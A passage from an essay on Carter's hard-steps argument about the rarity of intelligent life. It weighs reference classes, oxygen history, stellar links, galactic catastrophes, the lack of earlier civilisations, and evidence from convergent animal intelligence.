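Under self-sampling, counting animals among the creatures we might have been can make a large difference. Suppose that each of the billion planets has the same number of sentient animals, and that the step in question is from animals to human intelligence. Animals vastly outnumber people, so a randomly chosen creature is very unlikely to be a person, but it is about 58 times as likely to be one if 70% of planets produce people as it is if 1.2% do. Once we take the date into account, the odds are 37 to 1 in favour of the shorter wait, the same as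 under self-indication.

This affects only the evolutionary steps that come after animals begin to feel. If complex cells hardly ever evolve, most planets have no animals, so nobody there can belong to the reference class.

The same thing happens under Brewer and colleagues' rule. They doubt that changing the class would alter their result about how common life is, and say that we can reason about life elsewhere without knowing which animals are conscious. But their condition seems to require a broad class here. The question of how many planets with animals go on to produce intelligence is partly about the planets that don't, so the class should include the animals on those planets. With animals included, Alice's existence favours larger values of φ almost in proportion to their size, instead of only ruling out tiny ones.

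A broad reference class also has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 10¹⁹ living insects, more than a billion for every person. If insects can feel, a randomly chosen feeling creature would almost certainly be an insect, so being human would be evidence, by more than a billion to one, that insects can't feel. Neal makes the same point about bacteria, which outnumber people by about 10²¹ to one. Under self-sampling alone, being human is overwhelming evidence that bacteria are not intelligent.

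*An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) weights each observer by the size of its mind, which makes being human less unusual. Weighting by neuron count would not be enough, because insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total by Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high estimate, more than a thousand times as many as all living people.

The best reason for leaving animals out of the reference class is that Carter's correction concerns only beings who can date their planet's history. If the class includes only such beings, the odds return to 1.6 to 1 in favour of slow evolution. This choice of class is reasonable, but research on what fish feel won't settle whether it is right.

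### Whether our existence is old evidence

Whitmire objects to the selection correction for a different reason. Scientists often support a theory with old evidence, meaning facts known before the theory was proposed. For example, the shift in Mercury's orbit supported general relativity, although astronomers knew about it before Einstein published the theory. If we gave every known fact a probability of 1 on every theory, no known fact could support anything. Whitmire argues that we should instead ask how probable an event was before it happened. After a coin lands heads three times, we can ask how likely that was before the tosses, and he thinks we should ask the same about life appearing on Earth. This is how he reaches a ratio above 10 in favour of an easy origin of life.

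His closest analogy is a person wondering whether her parents used contraception. Suppose couples have an 85% chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1% chance with it, and half of couples use it. Her existence then makes it 99% probable that her parents used none. This is correct, but self-sampling gives the same answer, because both kinds of couple exist in her world and 99% of the babies come from couples who used none.

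The origin of life is different, because it is either easy on all planets like Earth or hard on all of them. Whitmire also gives a matching version of the analogy, in which conception is either easy or hard for humans in general. He concludes that our existence makes the easy theory more than 91% probable. But on both theories everyone who exists was conceived, and only the number of people differs. Whether a person's existence favours the easy theory is therefore the same question as the original dispute over self-indication.

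Asking the question earlier doesn't remove the selection effect either. The farmer with the mousetrap could have predicted, before he caught anything, that his first catch would be a mouse. Similarly, someone could have predicted before life began that anyone who later studied the origin of life on their own planet would find that it had happened. Carter allowed that we can treat a fact either as evidence or as a background condition, as long as we take it into account. Our existence can still be evidence against some theories. Defenders of the correction can agree with Whitmire that it rules out the theory that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago.

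Whitmire treats Carter's argument about intelligence as separate and doesn't extend his objection to it. But if we should judge the origin of life as of the time before it happened, we should do the same for the evolution of intelligence. We would then leave out the selection correction and get odds of 37 to 1 in favour of the 4.4-billion-year wait. The reply to the objection also applies to intelligence, so in both cases the objection works only for someone who already accepts self-indication.

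Extending the objection to intelligence would also undermine one of Whitmire's premises. Like Carter, he assumes that two processes with different physical causes are unlikely to take similar amounts of time. He tests this by comparing about 3,000 radioactive half-lives with the length of a year, and finds that only 38, or 1.3%, are within a factor of ten of it. On this premise, intelligence should take either much less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable or much more. But our late arrival counts heavily against very fast evolution, and without the correction, our existence counts heavily against very slow evolution. The best explanation would then be that intelligence usually takes about as long to evolve as it did here, which the premise makes unlikely.

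## Checking whether intelligence had to wait for the environment

Carter assumed that the processes behind the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun "have nothing directly to do with each other". He also assumed that each hard step had a constant chance of happening per unit of time once the previous one was complete. If either assumption is wrong, intelligence may have arrived late for a reason other than its improbability.

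If Earth's environment became suitable for intelligence only shortly before intelligence appeared, then intelligence may usually evolve quickly under suitable conditions. Counting the time from Earth's formation would then overestimate how long it usually takes.

### Windows that opened one after another

Mills and colleagues, who also doubt that the usual candidate steps were as unique as they look, think each step had its own window, which opened when the planet's surface first met the conditions for it. The windows opened in sequence over billions of years, largely because living things kept changing the planet. On this view, humans came late because the window for them opened late. A new environment removes a barrier to an innovation but doesn't cause it, so it can explain why a step did not happen earlier, but not how it happened.

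Their main evidence is the history of oxygen. For about the first half of Earth's history, the air held less than 0.001% as much oxygen as it does today. Soliz and Welsh (2026) mention two signs of this in *Dearth of Photosynthetically Active Radiation Suggests No Complex Life*. Sediments from that time contain loose grains of pyrite, a mineral that oxygen destroys, and their sulphur has an unusual mix of isotopes that forms only in air without oxygen. Both signs disappear from rocks laid down after the Great Oxidation Event, which took place between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago.

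Oxygen then stayed low for well over a billion years. Most estimates of its minimum during this period range from 1% to 10% of today's level, though some are as low as 0.05%. Oxygen settled near today's level only 420 to 400 million years ago.

Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. Earth has therefore reliably suited humans for only about the last 9% of its history, though the air may have held enough oxygen for short periods before that. Open fires need about 88% of today's level, so industry based on burning fuel could not have come much earlier either.

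### Which steps could have been waiting for oxygen

| Candidate step | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | When the air first held enough |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | None | From the start |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | None | From the start |
| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | 0.1% to 1%, disputed | Disputed |
| Humans | 53% to 59% | 420 to 400 million years ago |

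A lack of oxygen best explains the timing of humans. It also explains why complex cells did not appear in the first half of Earth's history. But the earliest evidence of complex cells dates from 1.9 to 1.6 billion years ago, at least 300 million years after oxygen rose, and something else has to explain that delay.

Researchers disagree about how much oxygen the first animals needed and how much the air held. On some estimates there was enough hundreds of millions of years before animals appear in the fossil record, and on others there was barely enough until shortly before. One experiment suggests that a little oxygen may be worse than none. Researchers grew yeast whose cells stay attached in clusters, and the clusters became much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but hardly grew at 27%. Mills and colleagues doubt how far this applies to animals, because animals' single-celled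 ancestors probably had beating tails that could draw in oxygen, and could probably also live without it.

Oxygen can't explain the timing of the first two steps, because life and photosynthesis both began when the air held almost none. Mills and colleagues suggest other barriers. Life had to wait for oceans, and perhaps for the end of sterilising impacts. Photosynthesis may have had to wait for the sea to cool, since some chemical evidence suggests the early ocean was above 70°C, about the highest temperature at which photosynthetic microbes can grow. Many climate models instead put the early ocean between 0 and 40°C. If they are right, something else must have caused the delay, such as a shortage of land or fresh water.

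### What a late start does to the odds

If the window opened only 0.4 billion years ago, when the air first suited humans, and will close in 0.9 billion years, humans arrived 31% of the way through it, which isn't late.

If intelligence typically takes 0.4 billion years to evolve once the air is ready, about 96% of planets that get that far would produce it in time. With the selection correction, our date is only about 1.2 times as probable under this assumption as under an expected wait of trillions of years. A delayed start therefore removes most of Carter's evidence that intelligence is rare, but provides almost no evidence that it is common.

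Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tested this kind of objection. In one version of their model, land vertebrates could not evolve until oxygen rose, which they date to 0.8 billion years ago, and intelligence could not evolve until land vertebrates appeared 0.34 billion years ago. This change gave much more weight to fast evolution, but they still report a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence is below 1 in 10¹².

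That figure seems too high for the prior they describe. If each expected wait is at most 10¹⁰ billion years and Earth has a billion years left, the same calculation gives about 25%. Their main results have a similar problem. Two steps with waits of at most 10¹⁰ billion years can't bring the chance below about 1 in 10¹⁹, yet their table for two steps gives a 32% probability that it is below 1 in 10²⁴. They may have used a much wider range of waiting times than they state, so their probabilities for very small chances need checking. The qualitative point holds with either range, since switching the rates on late makes fast evolution more plausible without ruling out very slow evolution.

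### Whether the coincidence disappears or moves

Oxygen took about 4 billion years after Earth became habitable to reach a level that suits humans, which is 75% of Earth's 5.3-billion-year habitable window. If oxygen explains why we arrived late, we still have to explain why oxygen took so long, and Carter's three possibilities apply to that question too.

If oxygen usually builds up much faster than it did on Earth, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay suggested in 1996 that plate tectonics kept Earth's oxygen low, and that complex life might appear in as little as 100 million years on a planet without plate tectonics. If such planets were common and otherwise suitable, most observers would appear much earlier in their planet's history than we did.

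If oxygen usually takes much longer to build up than a planet stays habitable, its rise on Earth was itself a hard step. Mills and colleagues accept that such "geologic" hard steps would preserve a version of Carter's model, even if every biological step were easy. They say they have not falsified Carter's model, only formulated a testable alternative.

The remaining possibility is that oxygen typically takes about as long to rise as it did on Earth. Mills and colleagues argue that once microbes released oxygen, it was bound to rise eventually. They cite models in which the stepwise rise follows from Earth's chemical cycles, with no special trigger. But these models describe only one planet, and Mills and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether Earth's pace was fast, typical or slow.

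It is also uncertain how long oxygen took to build up in the air after microbes began producing it. *The Great Oxidation Event (GOE)* (2025) describes two genetic studies that disagree. One dates oxygen-producing photosynthesis to no earlier than 2.6 billion years ago, and the other to at least several hundred million years before the build-up. The *White Paper on Phototrophic Biosignatures* (2026) presents evidence for the longer delay and suggests that competition from microbes whose photosynthesis releases no oxygen may have contributed to it.

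If the delay between the first oxygen producers and the change in the air was short, possibly within about 100,000 years, then the long wait was for photosynthesis to evolve, which could have been a biological hard step. If the delay was long, the cause may have been geological, such as changes in volcanoes or the crust as Earth's interior cooled. That cooling has no obvious connection with the brightening of the Sun, so it would still be a coincidence that the two took similar lengths of time.

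The coincidence is milder if oxygen rises at very different rates on different planets. Suppose it takes anywhere from 0.5 to 50 billion years to reach the level humans need, with every factor of ten equally likely, and intelligence always follows 0.4 billion years later. About half of planets with a window as long as Earth's would then produce observers, and about 9% of those observers would arrive as late as we did or later. Our date would be about four times as probable with five hard steps as with this range of oxygen times, and less than twice as probable with one hard step. These ratios would not give someone who already thought the range plausible a strong reason to abandon it for hard steps.

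Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that a rival model has to explain every long delay, including the one before complex cells. They add that with enough assumptions anyone could build a model in which each step had to happen when it did, and they consider rare chance events the simpler explanation. But geologists have independent evidence that oxygen rose late, and humans need oxygen, so at least part of the delay can be explained without an assumption made to fit the dates.

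### Livio's link between starlight and evolution

The coincidence would need no further explanation if stars influenced how long evolution takes. The astrophysicist Mario Livio's 1999 paper *How Rare Are Extraterrestrial Civilizations and When Did They Emerge?* showed how this could happen.

Ultraviolet light kills unprotected cells, so life on land may have had to wait for a layer of ozone, which is a form of oxygen. Livio took the first oxygen to come from water vapour, which ultraviolet light splits in the upper air. The stronger the star's ultraviolet light, the sooner the oxygen builds up. Long-lived stars are dimmer and give off less of this light, so evolution should take longer around them. Livio's estimate for the time until life appears on land is

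evolution time / star's lifetime ≈ 0.4 × (star's lifetime / Sun's lifetime)^1.7

Life reaches land 12% of the way through the lifetime of a star that lasts half as long as the Sun. It reaches land 40% of the way through the Sun's lifetime, and only at the end for a star that lasts about 17 billion years. Life never reaches land around stars that last longer.

Long-lived stars are also more numerous than short-lived ones, so most stars that get land life should be near the limit, where evolution takes about as long as the star lasts. Livio assumes that the number of stars rises in proportion to their lifetime. If so, and if the shortest-lived suitable stars last 3 billion years, then in about two-thirds of cases land life appears later in the star's life than it did on Earth. Our late arrival would then be ordinary, and we could infer nothing from it about how rare intelligence is.

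Livio cautioned that this model only showed that a link could exist and was not realistic. He also noted its main weakness, which is that if evolution times vary enormously between planets around similar stars, the link has little effect and Carter's argument applies again.

The model's chemistry is also doubtful. Livio's formula depends on oxygen from the splitting of water, but in *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018), he grants that living things made most of Earth's oxygen. *Physical constraints for the evolution of life on exoplanets* (2018) describes a different route that could preserve the link between a star's lifetime and the time oxygen takes to build up. Microbes turn organic matter into methane, which ultraviolet light breaks up, and the hydrogen escapes to space, leaving more oxygen behind. Stronger ultraviolet light would again speed up the process. But small red stars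 give off far more of the most energetic ultraviolet light, relative to the rest, than the Sun does, so the time might not increase steadily with a star's lifetime.

Another objection, raised in *On The Timescale Forcing in Astrobiology* (2007), is that the model covers only biospheres very similar to Earth's and leaves out potentially habitable moons of giant planets. According to *Does the evolution of complex life depend on the stellar spectral energy* (2019), Livio and Arik Kopelman proposed in 1990 that low-mass stars may be unable to support life yet, but said that the exact threshold depended on details of physics and biology.

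Visible light might also link the two clocks, because photosynthesis depends on it. Soliz and Welsh considered an Earth orbiting TRAPPIST-1, a very dim red star, where it would get only 0.9% as much of the light that photosynthesis normally uses. They estimate that on Earth, about 0.7 billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the Great Oxidation Event. If oxygen production is proportional to light, the same delay there would be 63 billion years. Allowing for microbes that are adapted to dim light and can use redder light shortens it to between 1 and 5 billion years. Both estimates are consistent with Livio's claim that oxygen rises more slowly around dim, long-lived stars, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

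### Catastrophes that reset evolution

Another kind of link could come from outside a planet's own system. Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) argue in *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* that disasters affecting much of the galaxy may have repeatedly set evolution back. Their main example is gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions that occur when very massive stars collapse or pairs of neutron stars merge. By one calculation they cite, a burst in our galaxy could kill complex cells up to about 45,000 light years away.

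Bursts were more frequent in the past. If evolution is fast but bursts kept interrupting it, intelligence could become possible across the galaxy only once bursts were rare enough. Intelligence on Earth would then have arrived late for a reason that applied to every planet, and many planets might now be at about the same stage as Earth. Ćirković and colleagues describe Earth as perhaps rare "in time, not in space".

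They illustrated this with a simulated galaxy of a million habitable planets, 12 billion years old. Each planet had its own typical time for evolving intelligence, anywhere from 100 million to 10 million billion years, with every factor of ten equally likely. Each burst had a fixed chance of resetting each planet to the start. The number of planets with intelligence grew smoothly when that chance was low, but when it was high, the number stayed flat for about a billion years at a time and then jumped, so the planets' histories were no longer independent.

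The simulation shows that shared disasters could synchronise planets, but not that intelligence is common. About a quarter of the planets had a typical time shorter than the age of the galaxy because of the range Ćirković and colleagues chose, which is a prior that the simulation doesn't test.

Earth's history also limits how much resets can explain. Complex cells have survived here for at least 1.6 billion years, so no burst has destroyed them all since then. Ćirković and colleagues mention a suggestion that a burst caused a mass extinction 440 million years ago, but animals survived it. In their simulation, the frequency of bursts falls by a factor of about 2.5 over Earth's lifetime, which is a modest change to explain why intelligence should be possible now but not earlier.

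They also object that Carter's reasoning treats evolution as a steady climb towards intelligence, an idea that most biologists reject. The hard-steps model doesn't need such a climb, because an unlikely event that evolution doesn't tend towards is still more likely to have happened after four billion years than after one. Their criticism is stronger against the model's assumption that nothing can undo a step.

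### A 2026 defence of hard steps

The environmental account is weakest for steps that needed no oxygen, such as the origin of life. In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) summarise the alternative proposed by Mills and colleagues, then argue that two steps, the genetic code and language, are difficult in themselves. These closely match Carter's original pair from 1983. Paul Davies, who remembered Carter's talk that year, co-wrote the paper.

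Prokopenko and colleagues consider codes that need an interpreter. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery that the genes themselves encode. Neither is much use without the other, so a working code and a working interpreter have to emerge together, while errors keep disrupting both. The researchers call this an algorithmic bottleneck and compare it to a saddle point, like a mountain pass where only a narrow path leads across and a small deviation to either side leads downhill. They argue that language poses a similar problem, since symbols are useful only among people who can already interpret them.

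This is a reason a step might be slow even in a perfect environment. Prokopenko and colleagues present it as a conjecture and don't estimate how long either step should take, so we can't tell from it whether the expected wait is 100 million years or a trillion. The early date for LUCA, if right, also means that the genetic code formed fairly quickly on Earth, though the selection effect allows for that. The conjecture doesn't contradict the oxygen record, and both accounts could be partly right. Humans may have had to wait for oxygen and then also needed an improbable change in how they communicate.

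### What the air of other planets could show

Other planets could help decide between these accounts because the selection effect doesn't apply to them. Mills and colleagues describe what telescopes should find on planets like Earth in each case. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare. If life is easy but photosynthesis or the rise of oxygen is hard, many planets should have air like the early Earth's, and few should have oxygen. If there are no hard steps, all the stages of Earth's atmosphere should be common, with older planets generally at later stages. Signs of technology should also be common on planets that are old enough.

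The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope NASA is planning, could test part of this by looking for ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light strongly. Blunt, Nielsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Method for Constraining the Capability of the Habitable Worlds Observatory*, simulated surveys of planets of different ages to see how well astronomers could estimate when ozone typically appears. They assumed the telescope could detect the ozone expected in an atmosphere with 1% as much oxygen as Earth's has today.

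With 30 planets, the simulated surveys could estimate oxygen's average arrival time to within about 50%. Even with about 100 planets, they could not measure how much that time varies between planets. This variation matters for Carter's argument because the coincidence is much milder if oxygen arrives at very different times on different planets. Blunt and colleagues cite a forecast that a telescope with a 6-metre mirror would measure ozone well on about 14 planets, and one with a 9-metre mirror on about 25. They also cite earlier work that found the observatory unlikely to detect a clear link between a planet's age and its oxygen.

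The ages of the stars are also hard to measure. The best method, which uses a star's vibrations, is accurate to within 10% or 20%, but others can be wrong by 100% or more. In the simulations, though, observing more planets helped more than measuring the stars' ages more accurately.

Blunt and colleagues calculate that finding no ozone on any of 30 planets would be overwhelming evidence that it normally never appears. This depends on their assumption that the times at which oxygen rises follow a bell curve. If oxygen instead rises on only one planet in 20, a survey of 30 would still find none about 21% of the time. Finding none could rule out the view that oxygen is nearly inevitable, but it could not show whether oxygen rises on one planet in 20 or on almost none.

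Finding ozone on many old planets and few young ones would support Mills and colleagues' account of the Great Oxidation Event, when Earth's air first held lasting oxygen. But humans had to wait for a later rise, about 400 million years ago, to more than half of today's level. A survey that detects only whether oxygen has passed 1% would not show how often, or how quickly, planets reach that second stage.

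## Testing the argument against long-lived species that never became intelligent

A lack of oxygen can explain why no animal built a civilisation more than about 400 million years ago, but not why none did for so long afterwards. Dinosaurs lived for about 165 million years and dominated the land for most of that time, but never built one. Neither did the older lineages that Klotz (2026) lists in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*. Crocodilians go back about 250 million years, sharks more than 400 million, and horseshoe crabs more than 450 million, which is 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

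Some people take this as support for Carter, because it suggests that evolution has no tendency towards intelligence. Others take it as an objection, because if suitable animals lived long before us and nothing pushed them to become intelligent, the four billion years before humans do not measure how long intelligence takes to evolve.

### Drift, pressure and chance

The case against a drift toward intelligence is good. Klotz points out that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In a stable environment, an animal does better to spend that energy on growth and offspring. Greater intelligence might only have increased a horseshoe crab's need for food.

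Klotz's examples exaggerate the point, however. He chose them because they have lasted a long time, often with little change, so they were unlikely to include a lineage whose brain grew quickly. He also cites a study in which bird species with larger brains for their size had lower death rates, so selection does favour bigger brains in some lineages. A trait can also evolve repeatedly without any general drift towards it, as flight did in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. The lack of a drift towards intelligence therefore counts against the idea that it is quick and inevitable, but we can infer little from it about how rare intelligence is.

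The objection is right that getting from a capable land animal to a human does not take four billion years, but Carter never claimed that it did. In his model, the time a step took on one successful planet is weak evidence of how long that step usually takes.

The explanation that nothing pushed these species toward intelligence still implies a slow step. If an animal becomes intelligent only when something makes cleverness an advantage, the wait for that pressure is part of the wait for intelligence. Dinosaurs would have faced such a pressure dozens of times if it arose every few million years.

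The objection would be stronger if the pressure depended on a lasting change to the planet, because earlier animals would never have had a chance. The obvious candidate is the asteroid that ended the dinosaurs' dominance 66 million years ago and left room for large mammals. But impacts of that size seem to happen at intervals of 100 million to a few hundred million years, so waiting for one can explain only a small part of the delay.

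### What 165 million years can show

The fishing formula gives the chance that dinosaurs would not evolve intelligence in 165 million years. If the expected wait for intelligence is 55 million years, that chance is e^(−3), or 5%, and a shorter expected wait would make it smaller. So we can say with 95% confidence only that the expected wait is longer than about 55 million years, a third of the time the dinosaurs had.

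In *Paleontological Tests*, Lineweaver (2007) uses more than one group of animals to test what he calls the "Planet of the Apes hypothesis", the idea that intelligence is so useful that other species would evolve to fill the role if humans left it. If that were true, he argues, we should find creatures on separate continents that had independently filled the "intelligence niche", and we don't.

Suppose Earth has had ten faunas, or sets of animals, that each evolved in isolation from the others for 50 million years. That makes 500 million years of trials.

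| Record without a civilisation | Total time (million years) | Expected wait must exceed (95% confidence) | Share of a 5.3-billion-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinosaurs | 165 | 55 million years | 1% |
| Ten isolated faunas | 500 | 170 million years | 3% |
| What it would take to show a hard step | 16,000 | 5.3 billion years | 100% |

Carter's conclusion requires waits longer than the whole window. To show a hard step by this method, we would need more than 300 isolated faunas of 50 million years each, and ten faunas are only 3% of that number.

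The limits are also compatible with intelligence being nearly inevitable. If a single fauna takes 170 million years on average to produce intelligence, it has a 99.5% chance of doing so in the 0.9 billion years Earth has left. The ten failures have a 61% chance of happening if the expected wait is a billion years per fauna, and almost 100% if it is a trillion, so they favour the longer wait by only about 1.6 to 1.

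Even these modest limits assume that each fauna was a separate trial, but real faunas were not fully separate. Monkeys reached South America by sea from Africa while South America was an island continent. Sharing a habitat also makes animals less independent, because clever rivals and prey may be part of what makes intelligence useful. Mammals and birds on the same continent are probably closer to one trial than two.

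The trials should also have started from similar points, but New Zealand had almost no land mammals, and small islands have fewer animals in which a rare combination of traits could arise. Ten faunas is also a generous count. Madagascar and New Zealand have each been isolated for roughly 80 million years and Australia for about 40 million, and South America was isolated for about 30 million. Those four total 230 million years, which gives a limit of only about 77 million years.

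### Whether an earlier civilisation could have left no trace

The calculation also assumes that we would know if dinosaurs had become intelligent. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, asked whether geologists would notice an industrial civilisation that existed millions of years ago. They define an industrial civilisation as one that harnesses external energy on a global scale, and they consider the period from about 400 million to 4 million years ago.

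An ancient civilisation's objects and bones would probably not survive. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is only about 1.8 million years old, and the ocean floor has no sediment older than about 170 million years. Cities cover less than 1% of Earth's surface today. Palaeontologists have only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaur skeletons, so a species that existed for as short a time as *Homo sapiens* has could easily be missing from the fossil record. Schmidt and Frank conclude that we would be unlikely to find direct remains of a civilisation more than about 4 million years old.

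Chemical traces spread further but are harder to interpret. Our industrial age will probably appear in ocean sediment as a layer a few centimetres thick. It will contain signs of warming, extra metals and, because fossil fuels come from living things, unusually little carbon-13.

During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, 56 million years ago, the planet warmed by 5 to 7°C, a large amount of carbon low in carbon-13 entered the air and oceans, possibly in less than 5,000 years, and several metals became more abundant. Most of these changes match those expected from human activity in direction and rough size. Magma intruding into carbon-rich sediments could explain them, so they are not evidence of industry.

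Some traces would be much more distinctive, such as plastics, synthetic chemicals, or plutonium-244 from a nuclear war. Plutonium-244 has a half-life of 81 million years, and its only known natural source is exploding stars. But another species might never make any of these materials. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to look for alien technology, suggests checking deep sediments for microplastics and the rock record for anomalies that large mines could have left.

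Schmidt and Frank strongly doubt that any such civilisation existed. They also warn that people could imagine a civilisation to explain almost any odd geological layer, so nobody should propose one merely because there is no other explanation yet.

Schmidt and Frank's analysis still weakens the limit. If we had only a 50% chance of noticing a dinosaur civilisation, the 165 million years would count as 82.5 million, and the limit would fall from 55 million years to about 27 million. How much to reduce the limit depends on how long the civilisation lasted. Our industrial age has lasted about 300 years, and geologists could miss another that short. A civilisation that lasted millions of years should leave more traces, though Schmidt and Frank note that it would have had to live sustainably to survive, which would make those traces fainter.

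Fossils of related species provide another check. Upright apes lived for millions of years before humans built factories, and several large-brained human species evolved and died out. A clever dinosaur would presumably also have had clever relatives, over a period long enough for some of their skulls to fossilise.

### Who would be here to count the dinosaurs

If a dinosaur species had built a lasting civilisation 100 million years ago, it would probably have spread across the planet as we have, and our small mammal ancestors would never have had the chance to evolve intelligence. The dinosaurs might then have wondered why intelligence arrived when it did, and they too would have found no earlier civilisation in the rocks. If a civilisation usually prevents later ones, almost all observers belong to the first civilisation on their planet and will find no trace of an earlier one, whether intelligence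 typically takes 50 million years to evolve or 50 trillion.

The dinosaurs' 165 million years without intelligence carry some information, but the date of our arrival already includes it. Suppose the last step could have happened at any time since vertebrates settled on land, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put at 340 million years ago, and that the window closes in 0.9 billion years. After correcting for selection, our arrival date is about 21 times less likely if the expected wait is 55 million years than if it is extremely long. The date is about equally likely if the expected wait is 170 million years or extremely long. These figures already account for every animal that failed to become intelligent before us, so adding the dinosaurs as further evidence would count them twice.

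Isolated lineages that survived into our time are better evidence. Our ancestors made stone tools for more than two million years before anyone built a city, without stopping other animals from evolving. If an Australian marsupial had begun to make tools and fires 5 million years ago, apes in Africa could still have become human. People would then have met the toolmakers, or found their hearths, when they reached Australia. They found neither, and our existence did not guarantee that result.

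The absence of a second civilisation on Earth is also limited as evidence, because we should expect it even if intelligence evolves fairly easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have wiped out all other upright apes and are firmly established as the dominant toolmaker. If the first intelligent species usually does this, most civilisations will find no rivals at their own level. A rival that evolved independently would have had to arise at almost the same time as us. With ten isolated faunas and an expected wait of 170 million years in each, the chance of another intelligent species evolving within the 300,000 years of our species' history is under 2%. The absence of species partway to intelligence is more informative.

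### Contingency and convergence

Biologists had argued about this long before Carter. In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson wrote that humans, like any other species, are a quirk of Earth's history and we shouldn't expect anything like them elsewhere. As Lineweaver notes, no extinct species has ever evolved a second time.

Stephen Jay Gould later turned this view into a thought experiment, which Blount (2017) describes in *Replaying Evolution*. If we could go back to the distant past and let evolution run again, Gould expected that it would produce a living world unlike the one we know, because small details of history can change everything that follows. He called this contingency. *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* places his view between determinism and randomness, since each event makes sense afterwards but was "utterly unpredictable and quite unrepeatable".

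In a 1995 debate with the biologist Ernst Mayr, the astronomer Carl Sagan replied that contingency is an argument only against another *Homo sapiens*, which hardly anyone expects. He was interested in "functional equivalents" of humans, meaning any creatures able to build radio telescopes. Each path to such a creature might be very unlikely, but with enough paths, one of them may well succeed.

Mayr answered that Earth's history shows how few paths lead to intelligence. Of the more than 28 animal phyla, or basic body plans, high intelligence evolved only in the chordates and perhaps in the molluscs, which include octopuses. Within the chordates, it appeared only in one small group of primates. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, Mayr also said that only one of the roughly 50 billion species in Earth's history became intelligent.

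Mayr's count is weak evidence of how often a planet produces an intelligent species. If each species had a one in 50 billion chance of becoming intelligent, a planet with 50 billion species would produce one intelligent species on average, and about 63% of such planets would produce at least one. The true chance per species could also be far lower, and we would still see one success, because we could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence arose.

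Sagan also argued that Mayr's evidence undermines itself. If we can generalise from Earth, we should expect other planets to have intelligent life, as Earth does. If we can't, we can't learn anything about them from Mayr's count. The first half of this dilemma fails because of the selection effect, since we could only be on a planet with intelligent life. But Earth can still be typical in features that our existence didn't require, such as how many other lineages became intelligent.

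The best evidence on Sagan's side is convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has collected many cases. For example, sabre-toothed hunters evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals, and image-forming eyes may have evolved about 40 times. If similar features keep evolving independently, intelligence may be one of them.

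Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations, thought the fossil record showed a trend towards intelligence, because brains have grown steadily larger in many kinds of animal. Lineweaver objects that this trend comes from the way people draw the graph. They choose a feature in which humans are extreme, brain size relative to body size, and trace it back through our ancestors. It had to increase along that line because they chose a line that ends with a large value. Plotting nose length along the elephant's ancestry would similarly show a trend towards trunks. Most lineages on the standard graph kept brains of roughly the same relative size after separating from ours.

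Birds, dolphins, and the group containing hoofed animals and carnivores are exceptions, since their relative brain size also grew. Lineweaver replies that their evolution was not really independent of ours. By his rough estimate, animals that supposedly evolved eyes independently had shared ancestors for about 3.5 billion years and had been separate for only 500 million, or about 12% of their history. They inherited the same light-sensitive proteins and many of the same genes for building a head. This shared inheritance, which aliens would lack, left them only a few ways to change, so we should expect similar results.

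This is a good reason not to generalise from Earth's animals to life that began separately, but a much weaker reason to think that the last part of our own history was hard. The final step started from an animal with a head, nerves and a brain, so convergence among such animals is direct evidence of how hard that step was.

### Crows, octopuses and Neanderthals

Shulman and Bostrom explain why animals outside our own line are useful evidence. Our existence guarantees that every ability we needed evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of those abilities also evolved in other animals, such as ravens. If an ability did also evolve far from our line, its evolution is therefore unlikely to be extremely improbable.

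The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use, and for their size they have more nervous tissue than fish or reptiles. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

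Mills and colleagues conclude that humans differ from other animals mostly in degree. They cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other species. Wolves, dogs and monkeys, for example, can follow another animal's gaze.

*The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us*, a post on an internet forum, uses these animals to work out where the main difficulty in evolving human intelligence lies. If worm-like ancestors produced octopuses, and early mammals no cleverer than octopuses produced dolphins, then evolution from the simplest brains to dolphin intelligence should be fairly easy. The main difficulty must then lie either before the first central nervous system or between dolphins and us. The post favours the earlier stage. Its argument assumes that intelligence lies on something like a single scale, which is doubtful for animals as different as octopuses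 and dolphins.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a clever animal's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can beat every human at chess but do little else. They add that all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Neurons evolved only once, so their evolution may have been extremely unlikely. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence. Lineweaver notes that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years, and octopuses have evolved separately from us for about 600 million, yet neither has built a radio telescope. But dolphins have no hands, and neither animal can light a fire under water, so something other than a lack of intelligence may hold them back.

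The other hominins, extinct relatives closer to us than chimpanzees are, came much nearer to human-like intelligence. Neanderthals made tools and had brains as large as ours. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, or even among primates, before our species drove the others to extinction. Researchers still debate whether we caused the Neanderthals' disappearance.

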